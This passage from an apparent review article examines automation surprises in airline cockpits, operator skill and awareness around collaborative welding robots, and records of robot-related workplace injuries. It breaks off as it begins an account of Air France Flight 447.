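Those rates can't be reliably extended to a welder who has worked beside a cobot for five years. Nearly half of the breaks in Tatel's data were shorter than a week, and the main analysis included none longer than two years. A straight-line decline must also eventually level off, because people can't lose more skill than they learned. The data don't show when that happens or how much skill a master welder would have left by then.

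## Surveys and simulator studies of automation surprises

When Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, the pilots knew it was gone. On an ordinary flight, automation can surprise a pilot even when every system works as designed, because the pilot has misunderstood what the computer is set to do.

Researchers began to study such surprises in the 1980s, as airlines adopted "glass cockpits", in which screens and computers replaced many dials. In a survey of Boeing 757 pilots, Earl Wiener found that the aircraft's behaviour still surprised about 55% of those who had flown it for more than a year. He summed up their confusion in three questions: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

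Wiener's ratings gave no detail about the surprises, so Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe theirs. Of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire, 135 replied, and those with a surprise to describe were probably more likely to reply. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, as did 79% of those with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft. Of all respondents, 45% said there were modes or features they did not understand.

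Twenty-eight of the reports concerned mode changes the pilot had not ordered. For example, if a pilot asked for too steep a climb, the system could switch modes to protect the airspeed, which could sharply change the rate of climb. Another 54 concerned typed entries that the computer rejected, often because the airline used three versions of the software that required different formats.

### One number, two descents

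A mode is a state that determines how a machine responds to a command. Mode confusion happens when someone gives a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots enter a number for the descent through a single display, and the system treats it as an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode.

Suppose the pilot dials in a 2.5-degree descent path, but the display is in vertical speed mode. The aircraft then descends at 2,500 feet a minute. At 140 knots, the intended path would lose only about 620 feet a minute, a quarter of that rate. From 2,000 feet, the aircraft would reach the ground in 48 seconds instead of more than three minutes.

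A pilot who glances at the display sees roughly the number they dialled, because the two entries look almost alike. Only a separate mode label distinguishes them, and a pilot who believes they chose the angle has no particular reason to read it. Designers may also have removed older clues, such as throttle levers that move when engine power changes.

Pilots can also change the mode without meaning to. Before the 1990 crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Because the aircraft was within that range, the selection also switched it to a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits in the stored flight plan. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within the range and so did not look for a change of mode. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact.

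Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, write that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation from what the aircraft does, and seldom from the displays. That can leave little time to correct the misunderstanding. Woods and Sarter consider surprises most likely when a machine acts without an immediate command, its user does not fully understand how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next.

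### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight to find gaps in pilots' knowledge, basing it on problems they had identified in their survey and while watching crews in training. Twenty airline pilots took part. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits and 8,500 hours in total. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft and had flown about 5,200 hours on older types.

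Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a fixed trainer with working instruments. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and triggered the planned events. During the flight, the researchers asked questions such as how the pilot would abandon the take-off or what the display would show next.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument landing. The pilots did much worse on questions about less common situations.

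| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 gave the full procedure, 16 left out a step |
| Which two main mode labels will appear during the take-off run? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| When does the mode for breaking off a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, 7 did not know |
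| How do you leave the approach mode once it has locked on? | 3 knew all three ways, 3 knew two, 7 mixed methods that work with ones that don't, 7 knew none |

Sixteen pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets the engine power. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttle levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. When the researchers asked about this directly, three pilots realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. The pilots only had to describe the procedure, so their answers are evidence of what they knew. In a real aborted take-off, some might have felt the levers move and resisted.

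The researchers staged one failure during the approach. At about 3,000 feet, they cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its pointers vanished from the main display, and the only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice while looking straight at the display, though nobody measured the exact times. Only 54% could explain the consequences of losing the signal, and 15% knew how a failure below 1,500 feet would differ. These percentages fit a group of 13 better than a group of 20, so some pilots may not have faced this event.

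The flight also produced unplanned surprises. Eight pilots switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were puzzled when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to switch on a mode that would act on it, making this mistake nine times in total. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made it, once each.

Experience therefore helped with everyday steps, but the two groups differed clearly on only three of the planned tasks. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots rely on a few familiar methods, so normal flying rarely exposes what they have misunderstood. After the flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

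Many of the pilots had probably never acquired the missing knowledge, because routine flying never made them use it, so this is not deskilling. It is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about diagnostic knowledge. In the bracket shop, someone who has pressed start ten thousand times may still not know what the arm will do if it restarts halfway along a seam.

The scenario targeted known weak spots, so the pilots' error rates would be lower on an average flight. They also had no real colleague to catch a mistake. But *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) still found surprises in a later full-mission simulation of the highly automated Airbus A320. Pilots seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the system did more on its own and its parts were more closely linked.

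### Three surprises a year

A simulator study can't measure how often surprises happen at work. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) analysed 200 questionnaires from Dutch airline pilots with a median of 7,500 flying hours, just over half of them captains. The pilots had volunteered through their association, websites or pre-flight briefings. Asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 reported an event.

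In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts reported from the same survey that pilots had about three surprises a year on average. In 90% of the events, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one event damaged an aircraft. De Boer and Dekker expect that about once every three years, each pilot will have a surprise serious enough to report.

Researchers also used the survey to compare two explanations for automation surprises. One is complacency caused by too much trust. The other is that people interpret what they see through what they already believe, and overlook clues that don't fit until the mismatch is too large to ignore. They then have to work out again what is going on, a process called sensemaking.

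| | Complacency explanation | Sensemaking explanation | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Falls considerably | Need not fall | Unchanged for 59% |
| Who notices | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot in 89% of events |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the system in that situation | "System malfunction" in 63% of events |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers support sensemaking on all three points, but the case is weaker than that. They counted "system malfunction" as a misunderstanding by the pilot because certified aircraft systems rarely break. They may be right about most of these events, but they could not check because the questionnaire was anonymous, and much of their conclusion about causes depends on this classification.

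Pilots blamed too much trust or complacency in 38 cases. The paper reports this as 12%, which is a share of all 315 causes the pilots ticked. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%, slightly more than the 19% for lack of knowledge, if that figure also refers to events. When asked about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge as only slightly more common than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

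Most pilots noticed the surprise themselves, but this is only weak evidence against complacency. A complacent pilot may also notice, only later, and pilots can't report surprises they never noticed. The finding on trust is harder to reconcile with complacency, though it relies on pilots' memory of how their trust changed.

Both explanations can apply to one event. A bracket operator might stop checking because the arm has never missed, then see a crooked seam and blame the steel. Mixing defective brackets into the pile would help keep the operator checking, but correcting the misdiagnosis calls for practice on faults that have more than one plausible cause.

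### Why so few surprises end badly

If 90 in 100 automation surprises end without an undesired state, pilots may be very good at recovering from them, or the automation may regularly mislead pilots in circumstances where errors happen to have few consequences. Woods and Sarter see some truth in both explanations. They regard minor surprises as precursors of accidents, and attribute the low number of accidents to pilots' expertise and to accidents usually requiring several things to go wrong together.

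Suppose 10 of 100 surprises ended in harm. If 80 would have ended harmlessly even if the pilot had done nothing, pilots rescued 10 of the 20 that needed them, or half. If only 20 would have ended harmlessly without the pilot, pilots rescued 70 of the other 80, or 88%. A survey would give the same result in both cases.

Some surprises need little intervention. One Dutch pilot described entering a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why it happened and was surprised for only a fraction of a second.

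To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the pilot had not intervened. They could recreate each reported surprise in a simulator from the flight data and let it run on without the pilot's input. They would also need to know how soon the pilot responded, how much height and speed remained in reserve, and whether the pilot had understood the cause. A pilot can recover by switching off the automation and flying by hand without knowing why the surprise happened. Flight data could also reveal mode errors that nobody noticed, which a survey would miss.

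People who handle mild surprises well may still struggle in a fast emergency. In *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (2017), 20 airline pilots recovered from a simulated stall, the loss of lift that the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover from in 2009. All of them had practised in predictable scenarios, but they had significantly more difficulty following the recommended steps when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. A bench test that a welder expects could likewise overestimate how well the welder would respond to a sudden failure.

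### Surprises beside a cobot

Cobots have hidden modes too. On many, the buttons that nudge the arm can move it along either the table's axes or the tool's. If the torch is tilted, a button that slides the tip along the table in one mode may drive it into the bracket in the other.

A cobot's state can also change without any visible sign, since an arm that is waiting for a person to leave may look the same as one that has finished. The accident OSHA describes, involving a dirty sensor reflector, seems to meet all three conditions that Woods and Sarter list. The worker gave no command to start, probably did not expect cleaning a reflector to restart the arm, and may have had no warning that it was about to move. The pilots' trouble with software versions could also recur in a shop that bought two cobots in different years.

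The biggest difference is that an operator can usually stop a cobot safely, whereas a confused pilot must keep flying the aircraft while working out what is happening. But stopping a cobot while its arm is pressing someone's hand against the fixture can leave the hand trapped.

Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. A drifting seam can surprise an operator without startling them, and it leaves time to think. An arm that swings towards the operator can both surprise and startle them, so the experiment with stalls is more relevant to that case.

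Pilots also train regularly for failures and normally fly with a colleague, whereas the Danish operators Cheon and colleagues interviewed had no formal training on their cobots. The pilots' good record is therefore weak evidence that cobot operators would understand a surprise equally well.

The Dutch questionnaire would work in a factory with few changes. Researchers could ask operators about the last time they wondered what the robot arm was doing, how they noticed, what they thought had caused it, and whether they had the skill and permission to correct it. They could then compare each answer with the robot controller's log. If an operator reported a malfunction but the log showed only an ordinary protective stop, the operator had misunderstood a robot that was working properly.

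## Observation and interviews in workplaces with robots

Researchers who visit a factory usually can't make its robots fail, so they seldom see a recovery from start to finish. But they can find out what workers do between failures, how much practice the job gives them, and who is allowed to touch the machine. Bainbridge and Böhle expected these conditions to affect whether workers can still step in.

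### Twenty to thirty interventions a shift

By 2015, one shop floor in a German car-body plant had as many industrial robots as workers. Its workforce had shrunk by 32% between 2001 and 2014 while automation grew by 25%, though nobody lost their job. Ninety percent of the workers had at least three years of vocational training.

One worker there looked after eight welding and handling robots. In an ordinary shift with no major trouble, this worker intervened 20 to 30 times, or once every 16 to 24 minutes over eight hours, mostly to prevent failures. The plant was available for production about 90% of the time. The sociologist who observed it argued that every further step of automation made the whole system more vulnerable to small disturbances.

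This fits Böhle's theory, which implies that such daily adjustments keep workers skilled and may be part of why the robots seldom fail badly. A manager who counted only breakdowns would overestimate the robots' reliability and might conclude that the worker had little to do.

It is hard to know how many of the interventions were necessary, because finding out would mean leaving the robots alone to see which ones failed, and few car plants would allow that. The robots were also conventional industrial ones in a complex, highly automated process, where a small fault can have large effects. Such a plant has more reason to keep a trained worker nearby than a small shop with one cobot.

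### Trouble that workers hear and feel

The same sociologist used 62 interviews at five assembly companies to examine whether assembly is as routine as forecasters of job losses assume. The interviews covered work ranging from one-off machines to high-volume lines. Experienced assemblers noticed small changes in the factory's background noise. Often they could not name the sound or its cause and knew only that the machine had a "belly ache".

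Experienced workers began listening as they walked towards the machine. A worker who knows how a station normally sounds can react to a noise they have never heard before, whereas an alarm detects only what it was designed to detect.

Workers also checked parts by handling them. A worker reaching into a basket might feel a rough edge or a changed surface, or see that a hole was missing, and catch a mistake from an earlier step without stopping for a separate inspection.

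One worker described a robot arm that moves parts from one side of a machine to the other and sometimes puts one down badly. If a part gets stuck even once, the worker makes an adjustment immediately. Otherwise the parts keep hitting the side, and each collision knocks things a little further out of place until every part sticks. The seam in the bracket shop drifted in much the same way, but here someone was close enough to see the first sign.

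Experienced workers did not fully trust the machine's messages. They were suspicious of a measurement that never changed and had quick ways to check it. Another worker explained that the machine might report a problem with a switch so well hidden that it took a long search to find. The repair could be as simple as moving the switch a millimetre with a spanner, which the worker did without waiting for an electrician.

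Not every diagnosis succeeded. One machine had 40 outlet valves, and a small crack in any of them could spoil its vacuum. The workers recognised the problem because they had seen it before. They had the suspected valve drilled out, but it had no visible fault. They then proposed that a mechanic replace all 40 valves every six months. They knew from experience what kind of fault they had but not where it was, and regular replacement would make locating it less important.

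These accounts are detailed and come from several companies, but they don't show how often the workers were right. People tend to remember strange noises that came before a breakdown and forget those that meant nothing. A researcher could record machines in the hours before known faults, mix in recordings of normal running, and see whether experienced workers could tell them apart better than newcomers.

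Even a worker with an excellent ear has to be close enough to the machine to hear it.

### Dutch operators who walk away

*Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 operators and 16 managers at 15 small and medium-sized manufacturers in the Netherlands. The firms had used their cobots in production for between six months and six years. Six used them for welding, four for loading machines, and the others for greasing, inspecting, drilling, packing or assembling parts.

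The job followed much the same pattern everywhere. The operator laid out parts in fixed positions, selected or wrote a program, started the cobot and watched the first few pieces. If these came out well, the operator left. The cobot then ran alone for five minutes to ten hours, depending on the task and the supply of parts. Meanwhile the operator prepared other work, made small batches, helped colleagues or went home.

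In nine firms, the operators' situation awareness had fallen since the cobot arrived. They checked on the cobot less often over time, or inspected fewer of its products. One operator measured one part at 11:00, one at 15:00 and one at 16:30 before leaving, and trusted the cobot fully if all three were good. In the bracket shop, where the cobot finishes a bracket every two minutes, a fault that began just after 11:00 could spoil 120 brackets before the next check.

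A stop is the easiest cobot failure to recognise when someone is watching. In five firms, though, operators noticed too late that the cobot had stopped, for example because they were far away or busy with another task.

All five firms were among the nine where awareness had fallen. If the two problems were unrelated across the 15 firms, this overlap would occur only about 4% of the time. However, the researchers took both findings from the same interviews, so an operator's story about a late discovery may have influenced both judgements.

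In the other six firms, operators stayed aware of the cobot's work for practical reasons. Some handled every part because they had to finish it or because company policy required a check. Others worked where they could see or hear the cobot. Some often walked past it, especially if they considered it prone to errors.

An error-prone cobot therefore kept its operator alert, as Bainbridge would expect, but so did a job in which every part returned to the operator's hands. A factory that wants alert operators can design the job that way instead of accepting an error-prone robot.

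Wolffgramm and colleagues assessed complacency separately, counting it as present if operators assumed that the cobot would keep working correctly and mentioned none of its limits. This measures what operators say about a cobot, not how often they check it. They found complacency in eight firms. In four others, operators did mention the cobot's limits, but their awareness had fallen anyway; knowing that a cobot can fail helps little if the operator is in another part of the building. Only three of the 15 firms had neither problem.

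Most firms still thought the cobot had made production more reliable. Twelve reported improvements such as less waste or up to 2% fewer defects. But six of those 12 had also cut back on inspecting products, so some defects may have left the factory uncounted.

### More problem-solving and less awareness

Seventeen of the operators sorted cards describing features of their job by whether each feature had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the cobot arrived. Fourteen said they did more problem-solving, and none said they did less. Cobots caused considerably more technical problems than manual work had, which somebody had to understand and fix.

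The reported increase in problem-solving seems to conflict with the fall in awareness, especially since both occurred at some of the same firms. Eleven of the 17 operators worked at firms where awareness had fallen. Only three of the 17 reported no increase in problem-solving, so at least eight of those 11 reported one.

Both can be true because the operators solved problems while writing a program or after finding that the cobot had stopped, but in the hours between they were elsewhere and knew little about what it was doing. An operator in the bracket shop could clear a jammed welding wire on Monday and replace a clamp sensor on Wednesday without realising that the seams had been drifting since Tuesday.

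The extra problem-solving is therefore good practice for faults that interrupt the work, but much less useful for other faults. It may also teach operators less than it could. Fifteen of the 17 said the job gave them no more feedback than before, and some found the causes of malfunctions harder to trace. An operator may restart a stopped cobot without ever learning why it stopped.

The three operators who reported no increase either already had relevant experience or were not allowed to troubleshoot. An operator without permission could call a technician for the same fault ten times and never practise fixing it. If the fault then occurs on a night when no technician is available, being given permission to fix it won't be enough.

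Programming also gives operators limited practice. Fifteen of the 20 Dutch operators said they programmed the cobot, whereas the nine experts in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* described most cobot jobs as little more than pressing start and stop. The experts also said that companies made little use of the cobot's flexibility. This was true of the Dutch firms, six of which used the cobot for only one to three types of product. Reprogramming was worthwhile only for large batches because it took a long time and new fixtures cost money.

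An operator can write a program once and then spend the next year just pressing start. By the time the program needs correcting, the operator may have forgotten much of how to correct it.

### Going back to hand work

The Dutch interviews contain some hints about manual skill, although the researchers did not test it. Operators still made some small batches that the cobot could not handle. For a welder, this is the kind of recent practice that seemed to keep pilots' control precise. How well it maintains a welder's skill depends on how much manual welding is left and how closely it resembles the cobot's work. Ten awkward repairs a month might prepare a welder better than a hundred simple seams, or they might be too few.

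Even welders who have kept all their skills may not be able to work fast enough to replace a cobot. At one firm, the welding cobot handled products three times as fast as people had, so returning to hand welding would cut output to about a third. An operator at another welding firm said that a person might keep up with the cobot for the first two products but not for a whole day. To keep delivering while the cobot is out of action, these firms need spare workers or finished stock as well as skill.

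At a third firm, the cobot did a welding task that requires good eyesight, so welders whose sight had deteriorated could complete the rest of the product. They might otherwise have had to give up the work. But they can't take over the task when the cobot fails, even with practice.

Some jobs should also not go back to being done by hand. An engineer interviewed for *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing?*, by Callari, Curzi and Lohse, described how workers had dipped units into molten solder by hand until the company automated the process, mainly for health and safety reasons. Another company used cobots for drilling because years of kneeling and drilling overhead can damage workers' muscles and joints. When such a robot fails, it may be better to stop production than to have someone take over, so the skill that matters is repairing the robot.

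### Replacing workers first and training them later

Callari's team studied how companies in Europe adopt cobots. They interviewed 39 people between March and December 2024 and spent two hours observing a car plant. Most of the interviewees were engineers, managers or academics, so the study is a better source on what companies plan than on what operators can do.

Callari and colleagues interpreted the interviews using paradox theory, which deals with goals that conflict but also depend on each other, so no single decision can resolve the conflict. They found three such tensions. Companies wanted efficiency but also had to consider workers' wellbeing, and they wanted to use what they already knew while exploring new uses for cobots. Companies also had to choose between automation, in which the robot replaces the worker, and augmentation, in which it supports the worker.

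The choice between replacing and supporting workers most directly affects whether anyone can step in when a robot fails, because replacement removes the job where people learned the work.

Companies tended to start by giving a cobot a simple task that a person was already doing, without changing the rest of the process. As they gained experience, they tried the cobot on other tasks, and some began to design processes with cobots in mind from the start.

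At this later stage, interviewees wanted more from their workers, including the ability to deal with robot errors as they happened and anticipate the effects of a change. One manufacturing engineer said that workers must first understand their own process and then learn how the robot works and what its limits are. They could then recognise when somebody had made a small adjustment and work out its effect.

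Other researchers using paradox theory have generally recommended that companies pursue two conflicting goals together from the start. Callari's team disagree, because they found that early replacement projects gave companies the experience they needed to support workers better later. Replacing workers first could plausibly teach a company about robots, but it could also weaken its workers' knowledge of the process. If a company takes its welders off the work and tries to train them as robot supervisors four years later, some will have left and others will have had little recent practice. The interviews can't show how often this happens, since nobody measured the workers' skills at either point.

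Several interviewees expected automation to make skilled workers more important, as people who oversee and improve the process. The Dutch operators' experience only partly supports this. Their work became more specialised and demanding, but many oversaw the cobot from a distance or not at all.

Some companies asked employees for suggestions when designing the new process, while others seemed to involve them only in adjustments after the cobot was in place. A trade union official pointed out that workers know things about their tasks that engineers may miss. A worker who helped decide where the fixture should go would probably find it easier to notice that it had moved.

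### Operators who never learned the trade

Three of the Dutch firms gave repetitive work to the cobot so that operators could do more complex tasks. Three others, two of them welding firms, used the cobot to create an easier job, which let them hire from a wider group of people during a labour shortage.

An operator at one of the welding firms said the job now included a little programming instead of welding all the time. This operator knows something about both welding and the robot. Someone hired later for the easier job may know neither, because the firm no longer needs applicants who can weld. The loss of welding knowledge might not affect production for years, until the experienced operator has retired and the seams begin to drift.

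A newcomer who has never welded would be a case of never-skilling rather than deskilling, and a firm should respond to the two differently. An experienced welder may need only occasional practice to stay competent, but the newcomer needs a full course of training and then enough real work to become good at welding.

Even a sensible division of work can make it harder for beginners to learn. One automation manager told Callari's team that skilled welders should do the work that needs their expertise, while robots make runs of, say, 300 identical pieces. This uses skilled welders well, but a long run of simple seams could also give a beginner the repetition needed to learn torch control. If the cobot makes all of them, the shop has to set aside work for learners or hire welders trained by another firm.

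Neither study followed new workers over time, so this danger is inferred from how firms described their plans. A firm could check for it by having recent hires and long-serving operators each weld a test piece and diagnose a simulated fault.

In the assembly interviews from the German-led tradition of research on experience at work, experienced assemblers knew that error messages from highly automated equipment still need interpretation. Someone who dismisses a message too early may let bad parts through, while someone who never dares to dismiss one has to call the group leader every time. Managers often miss this and believe they can staff the equipment with inexperienced people because the machines report their own errors.

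Assemblers learned to judge such messages mainly by dealing with real faults. They also learned by watching or helping maintenance workers repair their station. One said that the manufacturers' training was too general to be much use, and that they learned more in half an hour at the machine. Production quotas often left no time for this. A firm can therefore unintentionally prevent its operators from learning by sending them back to other work whenever a technician arrives.

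Wolffgramm and colleagues suggest that firms assign someone to watch highly autonomous cobots closely, ideally several at once. Since the task is simple, they think it could suit people in sheltered employment, for example. This person would probably notice a stopped cobot sooner, but would still need an experienced welder or technician to call to find the cause of a drifting seam.

### How job design affects practice

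The table compares the German car-body plant and the Dutch firms with the Danish factory that Cheon and colleagues visited.

| | German car-body plant | Dutch firms | Danish factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | One worker looks after eight robots | Operator starts the cobot, then usually leaves | Operators run a cell with two cobots |
| Robot reliability | Plant available about 90% of the time | Mostly steady once set up, some error-prone | New cell with unfamiliar errors |
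| Training | At least three years' vocational training for 90% | Mixed, and 15 of 20 operators program | No formal training on the cobots |
| Authority and help | Worker intervenes 20 to 30 times a shift | Some operators may not troubleshoot | No technicians on site in the evening or at night |
| Reported result | Mostly prevented failures | Stoppages noticed late in five firms | One shift sometimes returned to hand production |

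The German workers had the best conditions in almost every respect. They were well trained, had frequent contact with the robots, and could act on small signs of trouble. Because they had all these advantages together, the comparison can't show which mattered most. A Dutch firm might gain very little from sending its operators on a three-year course if they still worked at the other end of the building.

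The differences among the Dutch firms are more informative, because all 15 were small or medium-sized manufacturers and 13 had cobots from the same maker. Operators stayed aware where they handled every part, worked close to the cobot or visited it often, and none of these firms reported noticing stoppages late. This is reasonable evidence that job design affects whether operators notice failures. But nobody assigned the jobs at random, and some operators stayed close because their cobot was unreliable.

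At one of the six firms where awareness had not fallen, defects still increased because the operator was too far from the cobot.

Pietrykowski and Folster (2019), in *Boundary Crossings*, also found that the organisation of work matters. They compared three firms in the car industry that had introduced cobots to deal with labour shortages, quality problems or waste. The structure of the workplace influenced whether the cobots displaced, enhanced or expanded workers' agency (roughly, their scope to act on their own judgement), so the same kind of robot can lead to different kinds of job.

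A job can keep some of the skills needed to correct a cobot's work in practice while neglecting others. An operator who finishes every part by hand should notice defects but may never touch the program, while one who programs all day learns the robot but may lose precision with a torch. In the bracket shop, one job could combine inspecting every batch, making the first program corrections and welding small orders by hand. The interviews partly support the idea that inspection keeps operators aware of the cobot, but they don't show whether such a job would preserve the other skills.

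None of these studies tested whether workers could recover from a cobot failure. Nobody asked the Dutch welders to make a test piece, gave them an unfamiliar fault to diagnose, or timed how long they took to restart the cobot. The researchers also had no records of downtime or rejected parts, so they could say that something had increased or decreased but not by how much.

The Dutch operators also had to compare their present job with one they might have done several years earlier. Managers had introduced most of them to the researchers, and may have preferred to pick people who get on well with the cobot. Firms could take part only if their cobot was in use and had been operating for at least six months. This rule excluded any shop that had given up on its cobot after repeated failures, so the study may leave out the places where workers found recovery hardest.

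Unlike factory records, interviews and observation can reveal failures that workers prevented. At the assembly companies, supervisors often didn't notice how much trouble experienced workers had prevented, because there was no downtime to report. If the car-body worker's 20 to 30 interventions all succeeded, the breakdown log for that shift would be empty.

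## Records of accidents, outages and recoveries

Failures that workers don't prevent are more likely to leave a record. Regulators, insurers and accident investigators hold thousands of descriptions of people dealing with real machine failures, including some that no experimenter could stage. But people usually write these descriptions to establish an injury, a cost or a defect, and often leave out what the worker knew or tried.

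### Deaths while putting robots right

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 of the deaths, the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power.

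The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen of those descriptions also give the type of work, and in 12 it was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. So at least 29% of the people who died were doing the kind of work that a failing robot requires. The share may be higher, because many descriptions lack detail.

Maintenance came up in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 after that. The increase may reflect fuller records rather than more dangerous maintenance, since the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and later descriptions also named the type of robot far more often.

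Layne recounts several cases that government investigators examined in detail. One worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck him. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools from recent maintenance work, when the moulding machine started its next cycle. A third was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

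None of these jobs seems to have required a difficult diagnosis. The failure was in making the machine safe. A welder in the bracket shop could likewise correctly diagnose a bent torch and still get hurt reaching in to straighten it while the arm has power.

The records rarely show why someone skipped that step. The worker may never have learned it, may have forgotten it, or may have been in a hurry. OSHA considers the most common problem to be over-familiarity, in which people know the robot so well that they put themselves in a dangerous position while programming, troubleshooting or maintaining it.

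Frequent practice can also lead to bad habits. A worker who clears a jam every day may learn a lot about jams, but if nothing bad happens when the power stays on, they also come to think that cutting it is unnecessary. Cutting the power also takes time. If locking it off and restoring it took five minutes, a worker who did this 25 times a shift would spend more than two hours on it.

A careful worker can also get hurt because of someone else's mistake. In one accident that OSHA describes, a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the worker's hand. A lock on the power supply would have prevented this.

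Nobody recorded how many hours people spent on maintenance near robots, so it is unclear how much more dangerous intervening is than normal operation. If 24 of 41 deaths occurred during maintenance, and maintenance took up 5% of people's time near robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it took up 20% of their time, it would be about 6 times as deadly.

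Most of the robots in Layne's cases also seem to have been traditional industrial robots. A robot behind a fence can normally hit only someone who has gone inside the fence, and people go inside mainly to fix something. A cobot's operator may be within reach all day. Maintenance could therefore account for a smaller share of cobot injuries even if repairing a cobot is no safer than repairing a fenced robot.

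### Cobots in the injury data

Injury records rarely distinguish cobots from other robots, which makes them less useful here. Layne's search included the word "cobot", but the census had no separate code for robots of any kind, and only about a quarter of the descriptions mentioned a robot cell, cage or light curtain.

*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of less serious injuries. The researchers searched claims to the state's insurance system and had three people review each possible case. They identified 1,076 robot-related claims, 85% of which involved seven days or fewer off work.

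Suresh and colleagues classified 815 of these claims, or 75.7%, as collaborative. The reviewers classified claims by application rather than by robot model, and counted work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. A person who loads parts for a large conventional welding robot could therefore fall into this group. The claims also go back to 2001, when hardly any factory had a cobot. For both reasons, the figure doesn't show that cobots were responsible for three-quarters of the injuries.

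The lack of a cage would be a better clue that a robot was a cobot, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether there was a cage in 590 claims. Of the other 486, 336 involved a robot without a cage. These weren't necessarily cobots, since mobile robots also work without cages, and someone may have removed a fence that should have been there.

| What reviewers could tell from the Ohio claims | Yes | No | Unclear |
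|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot have a cage? | 150 | 336 | 590 |
| Did the robot have power? | 522 | 202 | 352 |

The descriptions were only one to three sentences long, and Suresh and colleagues did not count how many injuries happened during troubleshooting or clearing. In one clear case of intervention, a worker reached under a driverless vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

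Welders and workers in related trades made the most claims of any occupation, 123, compared with 56 for industrial machinery mechanics. These figures don't show that mechanics are safer, because the researchers had no count of how many people in each occupation worked near robots. Many of the injuries had little to do with a robot's movements. Overexertion, for example while lifting robot parts or loading workpieces, accounted for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips for another 114.

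Ninety-eight claims came from temporary agency workers placed in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training. They are perhaps the least likely to know how to make an unfamiliar cell safe, though the data don't show how many of the 98 were trying to correct a fault.

The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and robots may have contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates. Their data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. This gap is serious because large car plants have many of the robots, and at least 29 of the 41 deaths in Layne's data occurred at employers with more than 100 workers.

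Injuries between these two extremes appear in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The researchers called for more structured and detailed descriptions. Suresh and colleagues add that reports should include the robot's model number, which would make it possible to identify cobots.

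For now, the records are good evidence that people get hurt while fixing industrial robots. They can't show whether this happens more or less often with cobots. They also can't show whether skilled workers are safer than others, because the descriptions include little about training or experience.

### Air France Flight 447

In these robot accidents, intervening hurt the person who did it. When the pilots of Air France Flight 447 intervened, they turned a brief instrument failure into a disaster that killed all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic. The French air accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

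The failure began with the pitot probes, external tubes that measure airspeed. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' conclusion that ice crystals probably blocked them, so the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, so two copilots had to take over.

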